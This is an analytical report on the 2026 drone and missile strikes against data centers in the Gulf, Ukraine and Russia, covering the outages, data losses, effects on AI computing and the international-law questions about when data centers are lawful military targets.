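At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in the UAE (mec1-az2) and started a fire, according to AWS notices copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). About 17 hours later, mec1-az3 also lost power. Within minutes of the second failure, AWS began investigating errors in Bahrain, according to notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS first described all three incidents as local power problems. The following night, it confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone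 strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Some early headlines mentioned missiles, but AWS attributed the March damage only to drones in its notices.

The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such data centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not said whether the strikes affected its systems. Its use of AWS is also relevant to whether the strikes were lawful.

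The direct hits on two separate AWS sites in the UAE within a day are unlikely to have been accidental, even with hundreds of drones in the air. It is harder to tell whether the Bahrain strike was deliberate, because the drone landed near the facility and Iran had an obvious interest in claiming the result.

### From structural damage to water damage

The strikes damaged the structure of AWS's buildings and disrupted their power supply before firefighting at some sites added the water damage mentioned earlier.

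At the first UAE site, firefighters shut off both the grid supply and the generators while they put out the fire, so backup power could not keep the servers running. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the electricity back on. Its engineers also had to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems, and check that staff could work there safely. Water slows recovery further because wet electrical equipment must be inspected before it can be safely switched on.

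A drone with a fairly small warhead can therefore disable much more equipment than it hits. AWS has not published how many servers the explosions, fire or water destroyed, so it is impossible to say which did the most damage.

### Why several zones failed together

The effects of losing the first zone were roughly what AWS had planned for. Customers who ran their applications across several zones were not affected. AWS's main storage service, S3, kept working normally because AWS had designed it to survive the complete loss of one zone.

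S3 was not protected against losing two zones. When mec1-az3 also failed, customers had great difficulty storing or retrieving files. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, also had high error rates. Existing servers in the remaining zone kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The web page customers use to manage their servers also stopped working properly.

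Separate power and cooling protect a region from a broken chiller or a fire in one building, but not from an attack on several buildings. AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometers of one another so that data can travel between them quickly, but that distance offers little protection from drones that can fly across the Gulf. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) likewise attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy to physical damage at several sites at once.

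Strikes at different times could also defeat the design, because it relies on crews repairing one zone before another fails. Suppose each zone had an average of one serious failure a year, at random times. If repairs took ten hours, the chance of one of the other two zones failing in that time would be about 0.2 percent. If repairs took a month, it would be about 15 percent. An attacker who can choose when to strike again makes a second failure during repairs much more likely.

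Bahrain lost its second zone in April, at least a month after the first. The first zone was still out of service, and the whole region went offline. AWS later said that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

### Six months of longer and longer estimates

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew from hours to months as its engineers learned more and Iran kept attacking.

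| Date in 2026 | State of the sites | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One UAE zone without power | Recovery would take several hours; use another zone |
| March 2 | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone down | At least a day, then "prolonged"; move to another region |
| April | Second Bahrain zone lost; region offline | Keep moving to other regions |
| April 30 | UAE region unreliable; Bahrain unavailable | Several months |
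| September 15 | Both regions still disrupted | Some data is beyond recovery |

Some early repairs were to software. By March 3, customers in the UAE could store and retrieve new files, but retrieving many of the files stored before the strikes still depended on repairing the buildings.

Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. Tom's Hardware described an internal Amazon memo that classed some zones in both countries as "hard down" and gave no date for a return to normal. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted at the end of April. A ceasefire was in effect by then, so active fighting alone cannot explain the estimate of several months.

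On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore access to data that customers in its UAE region had stored only in mec1-az2, the first zone hit. AWS said it was still trying to recover the other two zones, including mec1-az1, which had been running normally in early March. It did not explain what had changed.

The loss in Bahrain was larger. AWS could not restore anything that customers had stored only in that region, in any of its zones, so the loss extended beyond the two sites that Martin described for the Council on Foreign Relations. AWS promised more news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which follows AWS's status feed, still showed a major outage in both regions on November 18.

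### What customers recovered

Most customers were able to resume work elsewhere. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Careem, a Dubai taxi and food delivery app, moved to other servers overnight and was quickly back online.

After the first zone in Bahrain failed, the other two kept working for weeks, and AWS urged customers to copy their data abroad. Most did so before the second zone failed. In the UAE, the second zone failed only 17 hours after the first, and for most of that time AWS recommended moving to the region's other zones as well as to other regions. A customer who moved to mec1-az3, one of those zones, would have had to move again the next day.

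Customers lost data if their only copy was in mec1-az2 or in Bahrain. AWS has not said how many customers this affected or how much data they lost. It says it cannot restore access, but has not said whether the strikes destroyed the disks or the data is unreadable for some other reason.

AWS waived usage charges in both regions for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and later suspended billing. AWS's revenue in the second quarter was $42.2 billion, or about $14 billion a month, so the two regions probably brought in about 1 percent of its revenue, and Amazon could lose both and still serve nearly all its customers.

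### What the strikes meant for AI

The damaged sites hosted ordinary cloud services, and there is no public report that the strikes stopped a frontier training run. Some smaller AI projects probably had to stop or move, because the strikes affected SageMaker, the AWS service for building and running machine-learning models.

An AI data center depends on the same kinds of power, cooling and fire protection, so a similar strike could plausibly keep one out of service for months. But the owner of a large training run would find it much harder to do what Careem did. A checkpoint stored on another continent would save the work done so far, but continuing the run would take thousands of connected GPUs that nobody else was using. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, head of an AWS partner company, as saying that computing capacity for AI is already scarce. A company that trained its main model at a single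 Gulf campus could also lose far more than 1 percent of its computing capacity in one attack.

### Threats against AI companies and Stargate UAE

On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies whose facilities they would treat as military targets. The list in IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, as well as the bank JP Morgan, the aircraft maker Boeing and the Emirati AI company G42. It does not include Amazon, whose sites Iran had already hit.

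The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose and track people for assassination. They threatened to hit one company facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting on the evening of April 1, and told employees to leave their workplaces.

On April 2 Iran claimed to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The emirate's media office called the claim "fake news", then confirmed the next day that the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Neither statement makes clear whether any computing equipment was damaged.

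On April 3 Iran released a video showing the site of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion campus under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran threatened "complete and utter annihilation". In the version of the threat quoted by Tom's Guide, the military spokesman General Zolfaghari said Iran would retaliate if the United States attacked its power plants.

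Stargate UAE resembles a frontier training campus much more closely than the AWS sites do. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. A missile or drone aimed at the base could therefore endanger the campus even if Iran chose not to target the campus itself. G42 said in September that work was going as planned, although the UAE was reconsidering the layout and protection of the wider project.

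Iran claimed another attack on AWS in July, the month its June 17 ceasefire with the United States collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) relays Iranian state media's claim that the Guards had destroyed the Bahrain site in response to an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction. AWS's services did not worsen because the region was already offline. In September, AWS explained the loss of the region without mentioning a July strike, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

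On October 11 Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened attacks on cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Later that month, Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) reported that Iran had drawn up plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf. Officials in Tehran said there would be "no more red lines" if anyone attacked Iran again. These threats, like the one against Stargate, are conditional, which suggests that Iran is threatening the region's data centers partly to deter further American strikes.

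In November the United States and Iran were negotiating quietly (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). By early December the talks had stalled (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). The United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks. AWS is replacing its equipment in the UAE while the site is still within range of Iranian drones.

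## Strikes on data centers in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the autumn of 2026. Russian strikes damaged or destroyed about ten in Kyiv in September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three that belong to the internet company Yandex, one that Russia's largest bank was building, and one that serves the social network VKontakte. The Yandex strikes are probably the best evidence so far of what a military attack does to AI training, because two of the sites housed the supercomputers the company uses to train its models.

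### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

An indirect hit damaged the cloud company De Novo's data center in Kyiv in early July, according to InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* ("Cloud targets", 2026). The sustained campaign began in September. On September 17 Russia claimed to have struck the De Novo site again, but the company did not confirm the strike.

Drones hit several sites in Kyiv on September 23. *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least four internet providers lost some of their connections and that about 100,000 households in and around the city had trouble getting online. The data center with the core network equipment of one provider, Utels, lost power, but Utels restored service to most customers within about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half of its network.

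More strikes followed almost daily. Russia hit equipment belonging to two web-hosting companies on the night of September 24, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). InternetUA reports that one of them, MiroHost, lost everything it had at the site. A strike on September 26 shut down a Cosmonova data center and interrupted several television channels. An earlier strike on that site had damaged only the premises. Russia also hit the Parkovy data center at least twice, and by October 1 Parkovy had stopped operating completely.

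Some of the damage was permanent. The telecom company Omega closed its Kyiv data center and had to move customers to backup facilities (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes*, 2026). Datagroup, another telecom company, said it could not restore one of its data centers after a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment and infrastructure there on October 19 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

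Russia's defense ministry said the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. On September 27 it posted a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The ministry also said strikes on Omega and the mobile operator Kyivstar had cut off internet services used by Ukrainian troops, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Ukrainian companies and officials described effects on households, broadcasters and businesses, but the military may also have had outages, which it would have good reason not to disclose during a war.

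Ukraine coped partly because it had backups elsewhere. When Russia damaged a Datagroup site on September 25, the company kept all its services running from backup sites. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, the government and private companies moved critical data and internet servers abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026). But the equipment that connects a Kyiv apartment to the internet has to be near Kyiv, which helps explain why the strikes cut off so many households even though the state's records were safe. In September the government was considering moving more computing capacity abroad or underground.

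Russia has continued to strike Ukrainian data centers. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, counted five struck in October, based on the defense ministry's own reports. The ministry claimed another strike on December 2, according to Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026), and one more in the Kyiv region the next day, according to a Xinhua report from Moscow. The Kyiv-region attack also targeted two 330-kilovolt substations, as part of the wider campaign against Ukraine's grid.

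### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine and has taxi, payment, shopping and cloud businesses. Kyiv described its attacks on the company as retaliation for the strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The table lists all five Ukrainian strikes and what each owner acknowledged soon afterward.

| Night in October 2026 | Site | What the owner acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
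| 7–8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Operations completely halted |
| 8–9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| 10–11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site offline |
| 13–14 | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) | An attack, but no effect on banking |
| 17–18 | VKontakte, near St. Petersburg | An attack, but no effect on services |

Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that the strikes were the first time Ukraine had made data centers part of its campaign against the Russian economy. Yandex has six data centers, and almost half of its infrastructure went down within four days. The company had prepared for an accident at one site.

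The outages affected more than Yandex's own products. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems at a fast-food chain, news sites, St. Petersburg's airport and services that monitor blood sugar for people with diabetes. Some customers said they could not access their money in Yandex's payment service. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food. Russian arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone sessions, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

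Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level after the strikes, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result. But a search company also runs many bots to index web pages, so part of the drop may have been unrelated to propaganda.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that the consequences of the strikes were worse in Russia than in Ukraine partly because Russia had insisted on hosting its internet services domestically. A 2015 law requires companies to store Russian citizens' personal data inside the country, and the government later blocked some foreign cloud services and advised companies not to use them. Decisions made abroad also isolated Russia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google limited their business with Russian companies after the invasion, and Yandex's data center in Finland had its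 electricity cut off.

The location of the data explains well how much of it was at risk, but the outages probably depended as much on how few companies and buildings ran the services. Ukraine's hosting and internet services were spread among many small companies, so a strike on one left the others running. In Russia, a single company handled taxis, payments and cloud computing for much of the country from a few large buildings. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that this made the buildings "an excellent target" strategically.

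### Sberbank and VKontakte

Sberbank's data center at Balakovo, on the Volga, was not yet running when Ukrainian drones struck it. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) calls it the country's top data center, but Sberbank had been building it since 2021 and the bank's systems did not depend on it. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reports that the strikes on the city killed one woman and damaged several homes. Photographs suggest that drones damaged the data center building and a hangar about 200 meters away, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

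Sberbank develops GigaChat, the main Russian rival to Yandex's AI models, and planned to install about 120,000 servers at the $1.4 billion site. An attack on an unfinished data center delays the project but can't interrupt a training run or destroy customers' data. The length of the delay is unclear in this case, partly because reports disagree about the original schedule. The Insider gives a planned completion date of early 2027 and The Moscow Times gives 2030, though the dates may refer to different stages of the project. Owners usually install expensive chips late in construction, so Sberbank probably lost building work and perhaps some power equipment rather than much computing hardware.

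The VKontakte strike is the hardest to assess. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian social media giant VK faces disruptions after data center drone strike*, reports that the network's connectivity fell to 56 percent of normal and that one outage tracker received about 6,600 complaints that Sunday. The company said its services had remained available as usual. Users did have trouble, but it was not immediately clear whether the strike caused it.

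There appear to be no reports of further Ukrainian strikes on data centers between then and early December.

### How soot can reach equipment far from the fire

A drone that starts a fire in one part of a data center may ruin servers in another part if the cooling system carries the smoke to them. The science publication T-invariant asked four computing specialists about this risk at Yandex's data centers. Meduza republished the article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

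Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, a method called direct free cooling. Fans draw the air in through filters and push it between the racks, where it picks up heat. This saves the electricity a chiller would use and works well in a cold country. But if part of the building is burning, the fans can draw in smoke too.

Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity. The metal lines on a server's circuit board are so close together that a few particles can connect two of them, causing a short circuit that can burn out the board. Other substances in smoke corrode metal, so a server that still works after the first day may fail later. How much soot reaches the servers depends largely on the condition of the filters.

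Operators can stop the fans and close the air intakes when they detect smoke, but servers cooled by outside air then have to shut down within minutes. Shutting down may still be the better choice, because soot can't short-circuit a server that has no power, and technicians may be able to save the equipment by cleaning it before they switch it back on. A site that loses electricity at the start of an attack could therefore lose fewer boards than one whose backup power keeps the servers and fans running in the smoke.

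The specialists said that liquid-cooling components offer better protection in a fire. A liquid-cooled hall needs much less fresh air and can recirculate its own. Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it was starting to add liquid cooling to its existing halls with "sidecars", extra racks in which the liquid gives up its heat to air. If a building still draws that air from outdoors, smoke could get in much as before. The specialists doubted that Yandex had finished the conversion at all its sites.

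Large new AI campuses use liquid cooling, so they should lose fewer circuit boards to smoke than older air-cooled sites. However, many liquid-cooled servers still use fans to cool their memory and power supplies. Water from firefighting could also damage equipment, as it did at Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

### Conflicting accounts of Yandex's supercomputers

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. Chervonenkis was the most powerful supercomputer any Russian organization had publicly disclosed, and it once ranked 19th in the world.

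On October 15, T-invariant reported that all three were out of service indefinitely. The four specialists were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity was seriously damaged. According to the article, cleaning could take months and replacing damaged chips could take years. A week later, Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that it was hard to expect anything to have survived intact.

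On October 26 Yandex said that the three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to more secure locations. The company said it would use them again to train language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

The specialists apparently based their conclusions on the fires and the cooling design, without inspecting the machines. Yandex knows what happened to its equipment, but it has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and it had said nothing about the supercomputers for more than two weeks. Its account is physically plausible. When Yandex unveiled the three machines in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in total, in fewer than 500 servers. Trucks could move that many servers in a few days. The servers would also have filled only a small part of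 the sites, so a fire could have missed them. Soot would have done less harm if staff or a power failure had shut them down early.

Both accounts imply that training on these machines stopped. Yandex's wording suggests that the machines were still offline on October 26, 18 days after the first strike. If so, a training run on Chervonenkis would have lost at least 18 days, even if every chip survived, unless Yandex could continue it elsewhere. For comparison, the cooling failure at CME's data center in Illinois lasted about ten hours.

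Satellite images indicated serious damage to Yandex's data centers, according to the Associated Press, but they can't settle the disagreement. Such images can show a burned roof, a collapsed wall or wrecked outdoor cooling equipment, and later ones can show whether repairs have started. It isn't possible to tell from them whether soot reached a circuit board, or whether the servers were still in the building at the time.

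NASA's satellite heat data showed several fires in Balakovo on the night of the Sberbank strike, but the instruments typically locate a fire only to within a few hundred meters, which isn't precise enough to tell which building in an industrial district was burning. A new benchmark result from Chervonenkis, or an inspection by outsiders, would be much better evidence about the Yandex machines than any image.

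### What Yandex recovered

Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days using its other data centers, and arranged for other cloud companies to host some of its customers. On November 10, it said it had restored access to about 97 percent of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes and had permanently lost the remaining 3 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

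This was a better result than Amazon's in Bahrain, where customers with no copy elsewhere recovered nothing. But Yandex's 3 percent is a share of the data, so it does not show whether many customers lost a few files or a few customers lost everything.

The buildings will take longer to repair. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, until roughly April 2027. Most of the experts the Associated Press consulted in October expected months, if not years. Kommersant's estimate is for repairing the damage, so it may not include the time needed to obtain new chips if Yandex needs them.

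The sites that Ukraine hit accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times. The newspaper attributes that figure to its October 12 article, which preceded the Sberbank and VKontakte strikes, so the figure probably covers only the three Yandex sites. It also includes the sites' full capacity, and Yandex described only part of the Kaluga site as disabled, so Russia probably lost less than 11 percent even at the worst point.

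### Replacing chips under sanctions

Russia would find burned AI chips much harder to replace than burned walls or cables. It has no factory that can make a chip comparable to the A100, which a Taiwanese company manufactures. The United States has required a license to export the A100 to Russia since 2022, and Nvidia closed its Russian office that year. Klimarev said that replacing the equipment might take more than a year or be impossible, because chips are scarce worldwide and sanctions restrict their delivery to Russia.

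An American company that lost the same chips could legally order newer ones and would need far fewer of them for the same work. China also faces American limits on the best chips, but Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own, so a Chinese owner could replace much of the lost capacity with domestic hardware. Russia could try to buy Chinese chips, but it would be competing with Chinese AI companies for them.

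Sanctions slow Russia's imports of AI chips but don't stop them all. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia in five months. Each can hold eight chips, so together they could have held almost 9,000, more than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers. Buyers who go through intermediaries pay more, wait longer and can't easily get repairs from the manufacturer, but smugglers have apparently delivered a few thousand chips before.

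Klimarev also said that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race", but it was already far behind. At 400 watts each, 3,800 A100s draw about 1.5 MW, while the largest American campus has over 1,000 MW for computing equipment. The loss would matter much more within Russia, where AI companies were already struggling to get enough chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times. An American developer that lost an entire frontier campus could legally replace its chips, but it would need hundreds of thousands of them during a worldwide shortage.

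## When a data center is a lawful military target

Iran and Russia said the data centers they struck were serving enemy armed forces. The strikes may have been lawful if that is true, but otherwise they were attacks on civilian property. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets these rules and binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all, and it matters most for sabotage in peacetime.

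### The two-part test

The most basic rule, called distinction, is that attackers may aim at military objectives but never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective by a test with two parts:

1. The object's "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action.
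2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing all or part of it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the same definition binds them as customary law.

An object that fails either part is civilian. The law has no middle category for sites with both military and civilian users, often called "dual-use", as West Point law professors Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu point out in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). For a data center, the important words are "use", meaning what armed forces do there now, and "purpose", meaning what they intend to do there later.

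According to Just Security, the first part is fairly easy to satisfy. A data center that processes military intelligence would meet it, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel records would not. Lawyers disagree about how close the connection to the fighting must be. Under the US Defense Department's manual, the contribution need not be direct, while an International Law Association study group requires a close link.

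The second part excludes speculative gains. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt also excludes economic and psychological ones, according to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, which discusses Ukrainian strikes on a Russian online retailer. Others take a broader view. The Public International Law & Policy Group (2025) defends Ukraine's strikes on energy facilities that earn money for Russia's war, and the United States has long counted some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets. Under the broader view, almost any large commercial data center in a country at war could be a lawful target.

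Even when a site passes both parts of the test, two more rules limit the attack. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and to choose a method that reduces civilian harm. Both rules depend on what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand.

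### A site running military workloads

A data center that an army uses to plan operations or run targeting software is the clearest case, and it would normally pass both parts of the test. If the data has backup copies, Just Security argues that destroying one of them still gives a definite advantage, though a small one that can justify little civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu think that spare copies may remove the advantage altogether, in which case the building would not be a lawful target. On either view, the legal case is stronger against a site whose chips the army can't replace than against one storing files that are backed up elsewhere.

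Contracts are another point of disagreement. According to Just Security, a company's contract with an army does not make its buildings targets, because a building can be a target only if that particular building serves the military or is about to. Alcala and Nasu accept that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough evidence of future use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have contracts to provide cloud services to the US military, but a company-wide contract doesn't show which data centers provide them.

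### A mixed commercial cloud site

Many cloud data centers have hundreds or thousands of customers, and an army may be one of them. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant legal view, military use can make the entire building a military objective. Moffet and Travers (2026) take a more restrictive view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that attacking a site with both military and civilian customers may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a drone can't pick out the military servers.

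If an army rents 2 percent of the servers in a building, the United States and Israel would treat the building as one target and give no weight to the damage to the other 98 percent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count that damage in the proportionality assessment. It would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the army's servers. Whether a strike on a large cloud site is lawful could depend on which view applies.

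#### Hospitals and payments

Both approaches count people whom the strike kills or injures indirectly. If patients would foreseeably suffer because a hospital lost a critical service, the attacker must include that harm. Inconvenience does not count. In Just Security's example, the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts would matter legally only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. Experts have not settled whether the loss of a system's function can count when nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged.

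Under these rules, only some effects of the outages after Ukraine's strikes on Yandex would count. A failed blood-sugar monitor could injure a person with diabetes, so that risk would count if Ukraine could have foreseen it, but a missed taxi would not. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group led from Aalto University and Oxford, reports signs that public bodies in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's email and internet-address services, so serious effects could also reach countries outside the war.

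Attackers often can't tell which hospital depends on which building, because cloud companies keep that information secret. But a planner who knows that a few buildings support much of a country's public services can foresee some serious harm without a customer list. Moffet and Travers would give such harm a lot of weight, especially where software runs water supplies and desalination plants.

#### Whether data are an "object"

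The rules protect civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data qualify. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought an object had to be tangible. On that view, wiping a company's records would not by itself damage a civilian object, though an attacker would still have to count any physical harm that followed. Other lawyers reply that destroying a hospital's only copy of its records can do more harm than destroying the disks.

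Whether data counts as an "object" matters a great deal for a cyberattack that deletes checkpoints or alters a model, but less for a drone strike, because servers are objects on any view. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, from NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn, notes that experts also disagree about whether an operation that only manipulates data is an "attack" at all. If it isn't, many of the targeting rules don't apply to it.

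#### What the defender owes its own civilians

A state that puts military work in a commercial data center also has a duty to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks on its military objectives. Just Security suggests using separate military data centers, or at least keeping military systems out of buildings that support health care or banking. Amazon already makes portable data centers for the US Defense Department that can run separately from civilian systems. Israel, however, has argued that big technology companies offer computing capabilities that its own data centers can't match.

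Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that where data centers are built in peacetime may determine how much danger civilians face later. The digital rights group SMEX thinks data centers should not be lawful targets at all, but it wants governments and companies to take precautions. An attacker must still obey the rule of proportionality if a government neglects its duty to take precautions.

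### A site training a model that may later have military use

Having trained a military model in the past is not enough to make a data center a lawful target, according to Just Security. If an army already has its own copy of the finished model, destroying the building where a company trained it gains the attacker little. The case for targeting the site is much stronger if it is still updating a model that the army uses in the war.

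Training a new model is harder to classify. Alcala and Nasu argue that a data center's "purpose" can make it a target before any military use begins, and that computers with exceptionally high processing power may qualify as alternative sources of military computing. They cite El Capitan, the supercomputer that supports simulations for America's nuclear weapons program, as an example of such power. Every frontier AI campus has exceptional processing power, so this reasoning could make all of them targets in a war. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is a target, and say that valuable computers may not qualify if the enemy has alternatives.

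The requirement of a definite advantage should exclude many training runs, because a run may have months left, its model may turn out to be poor, and the army may never adopt it. Military use would be much less speculative if a defense ministry had ordered that particular model. A general power to requisition computers is weaker evidence of military use. After the Ukrainian strikes, President Vladimir Putin demanded that Russian data centers make 10 percent of their capacity available for state systems at 24 hours' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state*. State systems need not be military, and the demand can't justify the strikes because it came after them.

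### Legal judgments on the Gulf strikes

In March 2026 there was no public evidence that any military was using the Amazon buildings that Iran struck. The US military generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. However, it could have had a reason to run some AI software in the Gulf, since shorter distances mean faster responses.

Just Security rejects the explanation in Iranian media that the strikes were meant to identify the sites' military role, because an attacker must establish that role before striking and, when in doubt, must presume that a site is civilian. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no current or near-certain future military use, but that too little information is public to judge definitively.

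Moffet and Travers call Iran's strikes likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, accepts that commercial data centers supporting military AI may sometimes be lawful targets, but does not find that the public record establishes this for the Gulf sites.

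American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers, who say there is too little information to judge those strikes. The same legal test applies to these strikes as to Iran's.

### Legal judgments on the strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia's justification fits the legal test better than Ukraine's, if Russia's factual claims are true. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) said the Kyiv sites gave Ukrainian forces internet access, data storage and mobile service. Such services can contribute to military action. Russia would still have to show that each building did so, and weigh the harm to civilians who relied on it.

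Zelensky explained the first Yandex strike as retaliation, saying "We hit back," according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Retaliation is not a lawful reason to attack a civilian object, because Additional Protocol I forbids such reprisals. The ICRC makes the same point about civilian energy systems in an article carried by the Star Tribune. Just Security reports that Zelensky had given a military reason in the case of the Russian warehouses, saying that they supplied components for drones.

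Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine both countries' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*. According to ANNA News (2026), a pro-Russian outlet, they found that Ukraine's strikes may have broken the law because Kyiv had not shown that the sites had military uses. Ukraine may have evidence that it doesn't want to publish, but it would need evidence for each of the three Yandex sites, since the military use of one building does not make the rest of a company's property a lawful target.

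Convicting a commander is harder than showing that a strike was disproportionate. Meduza explains that under the International Criminal Court's statute, the harm must be "clearly excessive" and the commander must have known to expect it. Prosecutors can pursue cases over attacks on infrastructure, as the court's 2024 arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system show.

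### Sabotage in peacetime

None of these targeting rules permits a state to attack a rival's data center in peacetime. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. The United States doesn't accept that distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

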